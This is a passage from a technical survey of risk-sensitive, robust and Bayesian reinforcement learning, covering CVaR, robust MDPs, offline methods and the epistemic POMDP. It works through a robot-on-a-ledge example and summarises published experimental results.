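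One study tested CVaR at level 0.1 on six Atari games. Using CVaR clearly raised the average score in Asterix and Assault and lowered it somewhat in Qbert and Space Invaders. The study suggests that caution may help an agent stay alive longer, which often brings more points, but leaves the question open. Because the scores are averages, they can't show whether the worst episodes improved.

### Why the tail covers some changes of environment

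The link between CVaR and train-test mismatch comes from a second way of writing CVaR, its dual form:

CVaR(α) = min E[ξZ], subject to 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

Each run has a multiplier ξ that raises or lowers its probability. The condition E[ξ] = 1 keeps the total probability at 1, and the cap keeps any run from becoming more than 1/α times as likely as in training. The mean return is lowest when runs are raised to the cap in order, starting from the worst, until their total probability reaches 1. These runs make up the worst fraction α, and all others have probability zero, so the lowest mean is the average return over that fraction.

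On the training floor, with α = 0.1, the probability of a fall may rise tenfold, from 0.0494 to 0.494. Successful crossings take the remaining 0.506, and the mean return is

0.494 × (−50) + 0.506 × 10 ≈ −19.6,

the same as the average over the worst tenth of returns. For any α above 0.0494, the calculation becomes

CVaR(α) = 10 − 60 × 0.0494/α.

This is less than the wide route's 5 for every α below about 0.59, which matches the threshold found earlier.

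The dual form guarantees that a policy's mean return in operation is at least the CVaR of its training returns, provided no return is more than 1/α times as likely in operation as in training. On the slippery floor, a fall has probability 0.224, about 4.5 times the training figure, so any α up to 0.22 covers that floor. At the top of that range, the CVaR is −3.44, which equals the mean return on the slippery floor. Choosing α therefore means judging how different the operating environment might be. A robot that is too cautious and takes the wide route gives up 2.04 per crossing if the floor turns out to be unchanged.

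Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, applied the dual form to environments with many steps. They imagine an adversary who multiplies the probability of the transition at step t by a factor δₜ. The factors can differ between steps and states, but along every run their product must stay within a budget η:

δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ η

The worst mean return the adversary can cause is the CVaR at level 1/η. Chow and colleagues use costs instead of returns, but the argument is the same. The proof is short because the product of the factors is a multiplier ξ for the whole run.

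The budget limits the product of the adversary's changes over the whole run, so the worst can't happen at every step. With a budget of 10, the adversary can make a slip ten times as likely at one step, or double the probability of a bad transition at three steps but not at four. Chow and colleagues see this as an advantage over methods that allow the worst at each step, which they consider very conservative. But many real mismatches, such as a worn tyre or an error in the simulated friction, affect every step. If all the transitions in a bad run of 100 steps become more likely by the same factor, that factor can be at most 10^(1/100), or about 1.023.

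The equality also requires an adversary that remembers earlier outcomes. Chow and colleagues write each factor as depending only on the step and on the states before and after it. An adversary restricted in this way sometimes can't raise the mean cost as high as the CVaR. Take two fair coin tosses that each cost 1 on tails, and suppose that the state before the second toss doesn't record the result of the first. With a budget of 1.5, the CVaR of the total cost is 1.375, but the restricted adversary can raise the mean cost only to 1.25. CVaR is still a safe bound here, but stricter than necessary.

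### Events that never happened in training

Multiplying a probability of zero by any number leaves it at zero. If the simulated floor never makes the robot slip and its policy makes no wrong steps, every crossing of the ledge returns 10, and the CVaR is 10 at every level. Even the most cautious agent then takes the ledge, and on a real floor with p = 0.20 its mean return is −2. The equations of Chow and colleagues have the same limitation. At α = 0, their most cautious setting, the agent plans for the worst next state among those with positive probability in training.

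Training with a very small probability of slipping protects the robot little better than training with none. Without wrong steps, and with α = 0.1, the agent avoids the ledge and takes the wide route only if slips occur in more than 0.83% of training crossings. A designer can add noise to the simulator or train the agent in many different simulators, but the agent's route then depends on the amount of noise. The guarantee holds whichever route the agent takes, but somebody has to know that slipping is possible and put it into the simulator.

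A rare event can also be missing from the data by chance. The robot falls in 4.94% of its training crossings, yet 36% of samples of 20 crossings contain no fall. An agent that learns from such a sample will estimate the CVaR as 10, however small α is.

### The agent's own mistakes in the worst case

The multiplier applies to the probability of a whole run, which includes both the policy's choices and the environment's responses. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the dual form this way, with runs drawn under the agent's policy. So the worst case at level 0.1 can make the robot's own wrong steps up to ten times as likely, as if the environment could influence the robot's choices.

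Suppose instead that the adversary can change only the floor and raises p tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.20. The mean return of the narrow route would be −3.44 rather than −19.6. The difference of 16.2 comes from letting the adversary worsen the robot's own errors too. The extra caution makes sense if the errors come from a motor that may wear out, but less sense if the policy takes random steps on purpose, because the designer can switch those off.

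The learning target determines whether such steps count. C51, QR-DQN and the algorithm of Clements and colleagues leave out random exploratory steps. On the training floor, an algorithm that leaves them out would learn a fall probability of 0.02, and its CVaR would favour the ledge at every α above 0.24. An algorithm that includes them would favour the ledge only above 0.59, so the two would choose different routes at α = 0.5.

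### Tests in changed environments

Chow and colleagues tested their method on a navigation task in which the map changed between training and testing. An agent had to cross a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles, and 5% of its moves went to a random neighbouring cell. Each move cost 1 and a collision cost 40. On the original map, they trained a risk-neutral policy to minimise the mean cost and another policy to minimise the CVaR at level 0.11. They then ran each policy 20 times on each of 20 altered maps, in which every obstacle had a 50% chance of moving to a neighbouring cell. The risk-neutral policy failed in over 120 of its 400 runs and the CVaR policy in only 5. On successful runs, the CVaR policy's average cost was about 4% higher (18.9 against 18.1).

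This is a large gain for a small sacrifice, but the budget result alone doesn't explain it. The adversary in that result can change transition probabilities, but it can't put an obstacle where there was none. More likely, random moves during training made it risky to pass close to an obstacle, so the CVaR policy kept its distance, which also helped when an obstacle was one cell out of place. If so, CVaR helped because the risk in training resembled the change in the test.

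*CAT* (El Hajj Chehade, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where the resemblance was missing. An agent took policies from two grid-world tasks with a danger zone and reused them in a task with a second danger zone elsewhere. When both the original policies and the transfer method penalised variance, the agent set off in the wrong direction and failed 80% of the time. When both ignored risk, it failed about 15% of the time. The result shows that caution about one danger can make an agent worse at avoiding another. It isn't direct evidence against CVaR, because the test used variance instead and the agent combined several old policies.

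In *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021) studied an agent that had to cross a gap in a strip of lava while the wind sometimes turned it. They calculated the return distribution for a light south wind, then kept those values fixed while they tested CVaR levels between 0 and 1 in other winds, with 100 episodes for each policy.

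| Test wind | Best level | Failure rate at best level | Mean failure rate | Failure rate at worst level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light south (training) | 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Strong south | 0.5 | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| Light north | 0.1 | 22% | 27% | 33% |
| Light east | 0.9 | 34% | 44% | 49% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that the right level depends on the wind and that users can't easily find it in advance. The ranking of the levels is weak evidence for this, because with 100 episodes per level, gaps of about this size would appear by chance even if all the levels were equally good. The failure rates are more informative. No level led to any failures in the training wind, but in the east wind even the best level failed about a third of the time. Lowering α didn't make up for having learned the return distribution in a different wind.

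Their remedy uses information from outside the return distribution. It measures how much the current state differs from those seen in training and lowers α when the difference is large. On a simulated four-legged robot whose friction and mass changed by up to 20% between episodes, its final performance was at least 14% better than that of any fixed α they tried. On a simulated hopping robot, it did about as well as the best fixed α.

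### Walking robots under added noise

Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether CVaR could help policies keep working when moved from a simulator to a real robot. They trained agents on three simulated walking tasks, BipedalWalker, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. A critic network represented the return distribution by 51 samples, and an actor network chose the forces on the robot's joints to raise the average of the lowest samples. After training, they added random noise to these forces at three strengths to imitate an imperfect motor, and compared the policies over 1,000 episodes and five training seeds.

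On BipedalWalker, the CVaR policies beat the risk-neutral one at every noise strength. On HalfCheetah, the best policy used a level of 0.9, which leaves out only the best 10% of returns. On Walker2d, a level of 0.5 was the most robust, and noise hurt the risk-neutral policy most. (Singh and colleagues number their levels from the other end, so their 0.1 is 0.9 here.)

The CVaR policies also did better without any added noise, so part of their advantage may be that they were simply better policies. The dual form can't account for the rest, because at a level of 0.9 it only covers changes that make a run up to 1.11 times as likely, and random forces at every step change the probabilities far more than that. HalfCheetah and Walker2d are also deterministic simulators, as Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) note in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, so runs with disturbed forces may have had zero probability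 under the policy that the critic was evaluating.

This raises the question of where the critic's spread came from. During data collection, the algorithm adds noise to the actions to explore. But the learning target uses the action that the policy would take without noise:

target = observed reward + γ × sampled return from the next state under the noise-free action

In a deterministic simulator, a state and an action lead to only one next state. Each exact update then multiplies any spread in the predictions by γ, so the spread shrinks to zero. The CVaR then equals the mean at every level, and the cautious agent has no reason to act differently from the risk-neutral one. Exploration changes which states the data contain, but it doesn't add spread to these targets.

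Bellemare and colleagues had found a similar puzzle in Atari games, where the learned distributions were often close to bell curves even though the games were deterministic. They list three possible sources of apparent randomness: different situations that look the same to the agent, a policy that changes during learning, and approximation errors. In Pong, the agent couldn't see the internal variables that fix the exact timing of a reward, so it predicted two possible outcomes. Bellemare and colleagues attribute the bell curves to repeated rounding to the fixed grid, the step that raised the variance in the worked example. Singh and colleagues' critic has no such grid, but all three sources could affect it. In BipedalWalker, for example, the agent senses the ground ahead only through ten distance readings, so some of the terrain is hidden.

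Approximation errors might even be useful. If one of two nearly identical postures leads to a fall, a network that can't tell them apart will predict a mixture of high and low returns for both. An agent that avoids such postures would cope better with disturbed forces, because a small disturbance can turn the safe posture into the dangerous one. This could explain the results of Singh and colleagues, but they didn't measure where the spread came from, and nothing ensures that the errors will be largest near a fall. Audits such as *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (2026) address whether learned spread can be trusted in this way.

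### One risk measure for chance and ignorance

The tail can also cover environments that the agent has never encountered, if the predictions include them. Rigter and colleagues built their method, 1R2R, on this idea for offline learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try anything out. Such an agent tends to choose actions that the data don't cover, because a model of the environment can make large errors about them, some of which look like high rewards.

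1R2R trains several models of the environment on the same data. To simulate one step, it draws a set of possible next states from the models and raises the probability of those with low estimated value, as in the dual form of CVaR. It then samples one state from the set. The agent learns from these pessimistic simulations and the real data. The drawn states differ widely if the environment is random or if the models disagree, so the agent avoids both kinds of uncertainty with a single risk measure.

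Rigter and colleagues show that, for normally distributed predictions, the variances from the two kinds of uncertainty add. If chance contributes a standard deviation of 3 to the value of the next state and disagreement contributes 4, the total is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The CVaR at level 0.1 is then 1.75 × 5 ≈ 8.8 below the mean.

In the two-route example, suppose again that the designer gives the slippery floor a probability of 0.2. Averaged over both floors, the probability of a fall is 0.084, and the CVaR of the narrow route at level 0.1 drops from −19.6 to −40.6. The slippery floor now affects the result even if the robot has never crossed it. This reduces the problem of zero probabilities, but only for environments that have a nonzero probability under at least one of the models.

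Rigter and colleagues tested 1R2R on a currency-trading task with a random exchange rate and an HIV-treatment task with random drug effects. The table gives normalised scores, averaged over five seeds, for the worst 10% of episodes and for all episodes. CODAC is an earlier method that learns a return distribution, and RAMBO is a risk-neutral method that learns from pessimistic simulations.

| Method | Currency, worst 10% | Currency, all | HIV, worst 10% | HIV, all |
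|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R with CVaR | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| 1R2R with a single model | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |

In currency trading, risk aversion doubled the score in the worst episodes and lowered the average score by about a fifth. Using one model instead of several made little difference, so most of the benefit came from caution about the environment's randomness. In a set of deterministic robot tasks, the only uncertainty came from limited knowledge of the environment. Training became unstable on some of those datasets when Rigter and colleagues removed either the risk aversion or the extra models. These results support the claim that one risk measure can handle both kinds of uncertainty.

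1R2R did less well on datasets that mixed mediocre and expert behaviour. On one of these datasets, from a walking task with strong random forces, it scored 10.8 in the worst 10% of episodes, while a simpler risk-neutral method scored 60.2. Rigter and colleagues suggest that methods based on a learned model perform poorly on such mixtures. They also tuned 1R2R's settings by running its policies in the real task, which a designer with only a fixed dataset can't do. The data came from the environment in which the agents were tested, so the scores don't show how 1R2R would perform in a changed one.

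*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changed the environment after training by altering its transition probabilities. Its method nests one risk measure inside another, and costs after the change were lower when the outer measure was CVaR than when it was the mean. Over most of the 20 stages of training, the method also had a lower worst-case cost than an algorithm that applies CVaR afresh at each step. Adding CVaR to a learning algorithm therefore does not guarantee the best protection, and the result depends on which uncertainty the CVaR covers.

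1R2R supports only part of the case for judging a policy by the tail of its returns. It does not learn a return distribution, yet it scored twice as much in the worst HIV episodes as CODAC, which does. 1R2R also applies its risk measure at every step instead of once to the whole return. Rigter and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to maximising the mean return while an adversary worsens the transition probabilities at each step. The adversary described by Chow and colleagues has a budget shared across all steps, which makes the worst case milder, but the one in 1R2R has no such budget.

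## The case for planning against the worst plausible environment

CVaR protects an agent against reweighted versions of the runs it saw in training. Supporters of the robust view focus instead on the environment where the agent will operate. They argue that a designer often can't say how likely a wet floor is, but can say how slippery a floor might plausibly be. So they recommend that the designer name a set of possible environments and choose the policy with the highest mean return in the worst of them.

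Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and Their Connection to Risk Measures*, contrast this approach with the Bayesian one, in which the designer starts from a probability distribution over environments and updates it with observations. They justify planning for the worst case by the Ellsberg paradox, in which many people would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. But this only shows that people dislike unknown odds, which doesn't mean a robot should be designed to avoid them. A better argument is the method's guarantee that, in every environment in the set, the policy's mean return is at least the worst-case value the designer calculated.

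### The max-min objective

Write R(π, P) for the mean return of policy π when the transition probabilities are P, and 𝒫 for the uncertainty set, which contains every P that the designer considers possible. A robust MDP is the problem

max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) ]

The designer picks the policy first. An imagined opponent, usually called "nature", then picks the environment in which that policy does worst.

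Satia and Lave published the first paper on robust MDPs in 1973 and noted that the problem closely resembles a two-player game. Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui gave the most common version its present form in 2005. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) presents the main results in a single framework and adds some new proofs.

In the two-route example, suppose the designer knows only that the probability of a slip, p, lies somewhere between 0.02 and 0.20. The robot still takes a wrong step in 3% of crossings. The narrow route's mean return is then

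8.2 − 58.2p,

which falls steadily as p rises. Nature therefore chooses p = 0.20, where the mean is −3.44. The wide route returns 5 on every floor, so the robust choice is the wide route, with a guaranteed mean of 5.

### Robust value iteration

In a task with many steps, the designer can't check every policy against every environment. Robust value iteration works backwards from later states to earlier ones, like ordinary planning, but with a minimum inside each step:

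v(s) ← max over a of [ min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) (r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)) ]

Here v(s) is the current estimate of the worst-case mean return from state s, r is the reward, and 𝒫(s, a) is the set of possible probability distributions over the next state s′ after action a. For each action, the algorithm finds the least favourable distribution in this set, then picks the action with the best worst case.

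To follow the calculation by hand, suppose the ledge has two halves, the robot never takes a wrong step, and γ is 1. The robot slips on each half with probability 0.01 if that half is dry and 0.06 if it is wet, and the designer doesn't know which halves are wet.

1. From the start of the second half, the mean return is 9.4 if that half is dry and 6.4 if it is wet. The worst case is 6.4.
2. From the start of the first half, a wet floor gives 0.06 × (−50) + 0.94 × 6.4 ≈ 3.02. A dry one gives 5.84, so the worst case is 3.02.
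3. At the entrance, the robot compares 3.02 with the 5 of the wide route and takes the wide route.

With γ below 1, repeating the update converges from any initial guess, as the distributional Bellman equation does for a fixed policy.

The calculation is this simple because any condition in one half can occur with any condition in the other, so the worst case for each half can be found separately. Researchers call a set of possible environments with this property rectangular, because in a rectangle any horizontal position can go with any vertical one. In an (s, a)-rectangular set, conditions vary independently for every state and action. In an s-rectangular set, they vary independently between states, but the conditions for different actions in the same state may be linked, and the best policy may then have to pick its actions at random.

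Under rectangularity, nature's problem is itself an MDP. Nature's actions in each state are the transition probabilities it may choose there, and its reward is the agent's loss. The designer can therefore use ordinary MDP algorithms to find the worst environment for a given policy. These algorithms are fast as long as the worst transition probabilities in each state are easy to compute, as they are when the set limits how far the probabilities may lie from an estimate.

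### What separate choices cost

Suppose the building has only one leak, which can wet either half of the ledge but not both. The probability of a fall is then at most 1 − 0.99 × 0.94 ≈ 0.069, and the narrow route's mean return is at least 5.84, so the robot should take it. But a rectangular set can't exclude the case where both halves are wet, so the robot plans for that case and takes the wide route.

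The loss can be much larger. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, a robot repeatedly chooses between two doors. One gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, and the robot then returns to the start. The good door stays the same for the whole run, but the robot doesn't know which it is. The table shows the best mean return a policy can guarantee, with γ = 0.9, under this description and two looser ones.

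| What nature may choose | Guaranteed mean return |
|---|---|
| Which of the two doors is the good one | 4.29 |
| Any p, where one door pays with probability p and the other with 1 − p | 2.37 |
| Each door's probability of paying, separately | 0 |

Under the first description, the robot tries a door at random, sees whether it gives a reward, and from then on takes the door that does. Under the second, p is one half in the worst case, and nothing the robot learns can help. Under the third, which is (s, a)-rectangular, both doors are worthless in the worst case.

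The drop from 4.29 to 2.37 illustrates a general result. Grand-Clément proves that when an s-rectangular set is closed and convex (it includes all mixtures of its members), there is an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Planning with such a set therefore gives the robot no reason to find out which environment it is in. I think this is a more serious drawback than the extra caution, because many operating environments stay the same long enough for a robot to learn about them.

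Researchers have proposed sets that keep some links between states. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, nature may depart from a reference environment at most k times in a run, and the algorithm adds the number of departures so far to the state. With a dry ledge as the reference and k = 1, this describes the single leak. The worst case for the narrow route becomes 5.84, and the robot takes it. The model assumes, however, that the agent can tell when nature has departed from the reference, and Grand-Clément asks how an agent that sees only states could know this. (The robot on the ledge doesn't need to know, because it makes its only decision at the entrance.)

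Other links don't help at all. In one model, the transition probabilities in every state are fixed mixtures of a few shared distributions, and nature chooses those distributions. Grand-Clément proves that if the reward doesn't depend on the next state, any policy that depends only on the current state has the same worst-case return in this model as it would if nature chose separately for every state and action, even though the model looks more realistic than separate choices.

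### Why the general problem is hard

Using the exact set, with all its links, may make the calculation impractically long. Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from Goh and co-authors, uses a map of towns joined by one-way roads. A traveller with no decisions to make starts in one town and collects a reward of 1 whenever she is there. Nature sets the probability of taking each road. The probabilities of the roads out of each town must sum to 1, as always, but so must those of the roads into it. Because of this second condition, Nature can't choose each town's probabilities independently, so the set of allowed probabilities isn't rectangular.

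The worst environment for the traveller keeps her away from her starting town for as long as possible. Under the two conditions, the average time between visits can't exceed the number of towns, n, so her mean return can't fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ). With ten towns and γ = 0.9, that is about 1.54. Her mean return can equal this bound only if some round trip visits every town exactly once. Any fast method for computing the worst-case return would therefore also quickly decide whether such a round trip exists, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

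No version of the step-by-step update can avoid this in general. Grand-Clément shows that the update gives the correct worst-case return for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set is s-rectangular once all mixtures of its members are included. Particular problems can still be easy, such as when the transition probabilities are known and only the rewards are uncertain. The mean return is then linear in the rewards, so a designer with a finite list of possible reward functions can solve the problem by linear programming.

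### Sets built from data

The most common objection to the robust view is that the designer has to invent the set. Its defenders reply that data can determine it. Suppose a designer uses observations from the true environment P₀ to construct a set 𝒫 that has a 95% chance of containing P₀. Let π be the robust policy for that set and z its worst-case mean return. Then

Pr( R(π, P₀) ≥ z ) ≥ Pr( P₀ is in 𝒫 ) ≥ 0.95

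If the set of plausible environments contains the true one, a policy's return in the true environment can't be lower than its minimum return over the set. This holds for sets of any shape.

In the two-route example, the robust choice switches to the narrow route once the largest p in the set drops below about 0.055. If the robot, on a safety rope, makes n test crossings of the real floor without a slip, the upper 95% confidence limit for p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which falls below the threshold at n = 53. A floor with p = 0.20 would pass this test about seven times in a million. But a floor as good as the training one, with p = 0.02, would pass only about a third of the time, so a designer who wants this guarantee will often reject a good route.

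The theorem applies only to the environment that produced the data, so the data have to come from the environment where the robot will work. Suppose the designer instead uses 10,000 crossings of the training floor, 2% of which included a slip. The 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 0.017 to 0.023, and the ledge has a worst-case mean return of 6.88 over that interval. The robot therefore takes the ledge, but its mean return on the slippery floor is −3.44.

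The form of the set also affects whether planning accounts for events that never happened in training. Bäuerle and Glauner allow only distributions that give zero probability to events with zero probability under the reference distribution. For some sets of this kind, they show that the robust problem is equivalent to minimising a risk measure, which ignores such events just as CVaR does. A set that lets each probability differ from its estimate by up to 0.1 avoids this problem because it includes floors with p = 0.1 even when the estimate is zero, though someone still has to list a fall among the possible next states.

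### Learning against an adversary

Robots with many joints have far too many states for a designer to write down a set of transition probabilities for each. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto et al., 2017) instead trains a second agent to apply disturbing forces to a simulated robot, rewarding that agent when the robot does badly. The two agents train in turn. The forces available to the second agent replace the uncertainty set. This makes the approach practical for neural networks but gives up the worst-case guarantee, because a learned adversary may never discover the worst disturbance.

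Results on one kind of disturbance may not carry over to others. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark with more than sixty tasks, can disturb the agent's observations, actions and rewards, as well as the environment itself. Tests on it revealed significant weaknesses in both standard and robust algorithms.

### Uncertainty sets for learning from fixed data

An agent that learns offline faces similar uncertainty about the actions missing from its data. In *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chenreddy and Delage (2026) build uncertainty sets over action values instead of transition probabilities. They start from SAC-N, which trains N networks to predict the value of each action and uses the lowest prediction for each action separately.

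Those separate minima have the same drawback as rectangular sets. Suppose one network predicts 8 for turning left and 2 for turning right, and another predicts the reverse. SAC-N assigns 2 to both actions, although neither network predicts that both are bad. A policy that turns left or right with equal probability therefore gets a value of 2, whereas each network would give it 5. Chenreddy and Delage replace the separate minima with sets that keep each network's predictions for different actions together. One version uses all mixtures of the networks' predictions (their convex hull), and another uses an ellipsoid that covers 90% of the predictions.

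The experiments varied the amount of data and used policies with three different attitudes to risk to collect it. The table shows scores averaged across the three types of policy, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and a reference policy scores 100. In RiverSwim, a small task, the agent swims against a current. In CartPole it balances a pole, and in LunarLander it lands a spacecraft.

| Task and amount of data | SAC-N | Convex hull | Ellipsoid | Policy that collected the data |
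|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 10 samples per state | 47 | 58 | 60 | 5 |
| RiverSwim, 1,000 samples per state | 99 | 99 | 100 | 5 |
| CartPole, 1,000 steps | 76 | 74 | 79 | 90 |
| CartPole, 100,000 steps | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 steps | 69 | 74 | 97 | 89 |
| LunarLander, 100,000 steps | 98 | 100 | 104 | 89 |

The shape of the set mattered most when data were scarce, especially in LunarLander, and hardly at all in RiverSwim and CartPole when data were plentiful. Leaving out the most extreme predictions may also have helped. In RiverSwim with the least data, an ellipsoid that covered all the networks scored 55, compared with 60 for the smaller ellipsoid, but the difference is small given the 3-point margin on each score. Chenreddy and Delage suggest that the smaller ellipsoid excludes outliers that would make the agent too pessimistic.

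With 1,000 steps of CartPole data, all three pessimistic methods did worse than the policy that had collected the data. The comparison can't show whether planning for the worst case is better than averaging, because all three methods plan for some kind of worst case. And since the agents were tested in the environments that produced their data, the results concern model uncertainty, not train-test mismatch.

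### Where the protection stops

The robust objective ignores the spread of returns within each environment. Suppose the building had a third route that returned 15.3 in 99% of runs and −1,000 in the rest, on every floor in the set. Its mean return would be 5.15, so a robust planner would prefer it to the wide route. Its CVaR at level 0.1 would be about −86.

Defenders can answer with Rigter's point that the spread in returns averages out when a policy runs many times. This answer works well for the narrow route but less well for the third. The robot would need about 470,000 crossings before the standard deviation of its average return fell to 0.15, the size of the route's advantage, and a loss of 1,000 might well end the series long before that. A designer worried about both risks can maximise the worst CVaR over the set of plausible environments instead of the worst mean, which here means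 choosing the wide route again.

Robust planning can also make an agent take more risk. Suppose someone adds a building to the set where the wide corridor is blocked and the wide route's return is −10. The wide route's worst case is now −10 and the narrow route's is still −3.44, so the robot takes the ledge, however unlikely the blockage is. Two careful designers could easily disagree about whether to include that building.

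A set that is too small fails in the opposite way. If the designer caps p at 0.05, the narrow route has a guaranteed mean of 5.29, so the robot takes it. The guarantee doesn't apply on a floor with p = 0.20, where the route's mean is negative. A higher limit would cover this floor, but no limit on p would cover an obstacle left on the ledge.

For a decision this simple, the designer can work out how slippery the floor would have to be to change the choice of route, instead of fixing the limit in advance. Judging whether p could exceed 0.055 is easier than determining its exact maximum.

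## The case for averaging over beliefs about the environment

A worst-case planner sends the robot along the wide route whether the slippery floor has a probability of one in two or one in a million. On the Bayesian view, this ignores something that designers usually have, which is a rough idea of which floors are likely. The designer should give each possible environment a probability and choose the policy with the highest mean return averaged over all of them:

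max over π of Σ b(P) R(π, P)

R(π, P) is again the mean return of policy π in environment P, and b(P) is the probability that the designer assigns to P. These probabilities make up her belief.

Suppose the test floor is either the training floor or the slippery one, and b is the probability that it is the slippery one. The narrow route's mean return is then 7.04 − 10.48b, so the wide route has the higher mean return once b exceeds about 19%. A designer who estimates b at 10% expects a return of 5.99 from the narrow route and chooses it, while one who estimates b at 30% expects only 3.89 from it and chooses the wide route.

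Supporters of this view accept maximising a mean. They argue that the usual mistake is to average over the wrong environments, as a designer does when she considers only the training floor. They also argue that she can make the robot careful without a risk measure, by lowering the reward for falling if a fall is really worse than −50. On the training floor, any penalty above about 91 makes the wide route better on average, and any CVaR level below 0.59 leads to the same choice, so in this example the designer can express the same judgement about falls through either number. Rewards are less convenient when the harm depends on the total at the end of a run, as with bankruptcy, because the state then has to include a running total.

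### When it pays to find out

A planner can account for how its belief will change as data come in. Suppose b is 0.2 and the robot has to cross the same floor twice, and can carry on after a fall. For a single crossing, the wide route is slightly better, with an average return of 5 against 4.94 for the ledge. With two crossings, the robot should start on the ledge. If it gets across, which happens with probability 0.916, b drops to 0.17 and the ledge has an average return of 5.26 the second time. If it falls, b rises to 0.53 and the robot switches to the wide route. This plan returns 10.18 on average over the two crossings, against 10 for taking the wide route twice.

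A Bayes-adaptive MDP is a decision problem whose state includes the agent's belief about the environment. Unlike the worst-case policy for a rectangular uncertainty set, its best policy explores whenever the information is expected to add more reward later than exploring gives up now.

### The epistemic POMDP

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) applies the Bayesian view to agents that train in a limited number of situations and then act in new ones. Its example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. The robot can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so standard training teaches it to rely on maps. If it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it would do better by peeking.

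The map shows exactly where the otters are, so nothing is hidden in the usual sense. But the robot doesn't know how to read every new map, and for its purposes the location is hidden after all. Ghosh and colleagues describe this as a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent sees only part of the state. They call their version the epistemic POMDP, and it works as follows:

1. Start with a prior belief over environments and update it on the training data D with Bayes' rule.
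2. At the start of each episode, draw one environment M from the updated belief.
3. Let the agent act in M until the episode ends. It sees its state within M but never learns directly which M it is in.

The central proposition is that a policy's mean return in this imaginary problem equals its expected return at test time:

J(π) in the epistemic POMDP = E[ J(π) in M | D ]

The proof takes only a few lines because both sides average the same returns over the same belief. If the true environment is drawn from the prior, as the proposition requires, the best policy for the epistemic POMDP also has the highest expected test return.

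That policy can look wrong in every environment the designer has in mind. Suppose b is 0.2 and the robot can stop and test the floor, which lowers its return by 0.5. On the training floor, walking straight onto the ledge returns 7.04, but testing first returns 6.54. On the slippery floor, going straight to the wide route returns 5, but testing first returns 4.5. Yet a robot that tests the floor averages 6.13, more than the 5 it can average without testing.

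Ghosh and colleagues prove a related result for agents without memory. An agent chooses repeatedly between staying put, for a reward of 0, and two kinds of switch. In one environment the first switch gives a reward of 1 and the second gives −2, and in the other these rewards are reversed. If the environments are equally likely, either switch gives an average reward of −0.5, so the best memoryless policy always stays put, even though staying is not the best action in either environment. An agent that remembers its rewards can try one switch, learn from the reward which environment it is in, and then receive 1 per step. With γ = 0.9, its mean return is −0.5 + 9 = 8.5.

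Planning for the most likely environment can produce a policy that does badly on average. Suppose that switching gives a reward of 1 per step in an environment with probability 99% and a reward of -100 per step in the only other possible environment. Always switching is optimal with probability 99%, but it loses 0.01 per step on average. An agent that acts at random loses half as much.

Ghosh and colleagues also showed the problem in a classification task. The agent saw a picture of a piece of clothing and guessed its label until it was right, receiving a reward of −1 for each wrong guess. After training on 10,000 pictures, a DQN agent that guessed wrong on a new picture repeated that guess. An agent that eliminated the labels it had already tried did better on new pictures, although the two did equally well in training.

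Choosing actions at random can also get an agent out of such a loop, but the randomness has to reflect the agent's uncertainty. In the clothing task, the best memoryless policy picks each label in proportion to the square root of its probability. Suppose instead that a goal lies at either the far left or the far right of a branching tree with ten levels. The best memoryless policy flips a coin at the top and then keeps to that side, so half of its attempts succeed. If it also took a wrong turn 10% of the time at each later level, at most 19% would succeed.

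### Approximating the belief with four policies

A belief over whole video games is far too complicated to write down. LEEP, the algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues, approximates one by resampling the training levels:

1. Draw four overlapping samples from the training levels.
2. Train one policy on each sample with PPO, and penalise each for differing from the combined policy.
3. To combine the policies, give every action the highest probability that any of the four assigns to it, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.

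If all four policies choose left with probability 0.9, so does the combined policy. If one chooses left with probability 0.9 and another chooses right with probability 0.9, the combined policy picks each direction half the time. The combined policy therefore acts more randomly in situations where the training data leave the best action unclear. The penalty matters because Ghosh and colleagues can guarantee the combined policy a good return only if the four policies do well on their own samples and a single policy can imitate them all.

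LEEP was tested on Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels. The agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played levels from the full range. LEEP had higher test returns than PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In BigFish, its test return was about the same but varied less between training seeds. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's test return fell during training and ended below that of its initial random policy, which didn't happen with LEEP. Four policies trained without the penalty beat PPO but not LEEP, so LEEP's gain didn't come only from having several policies.

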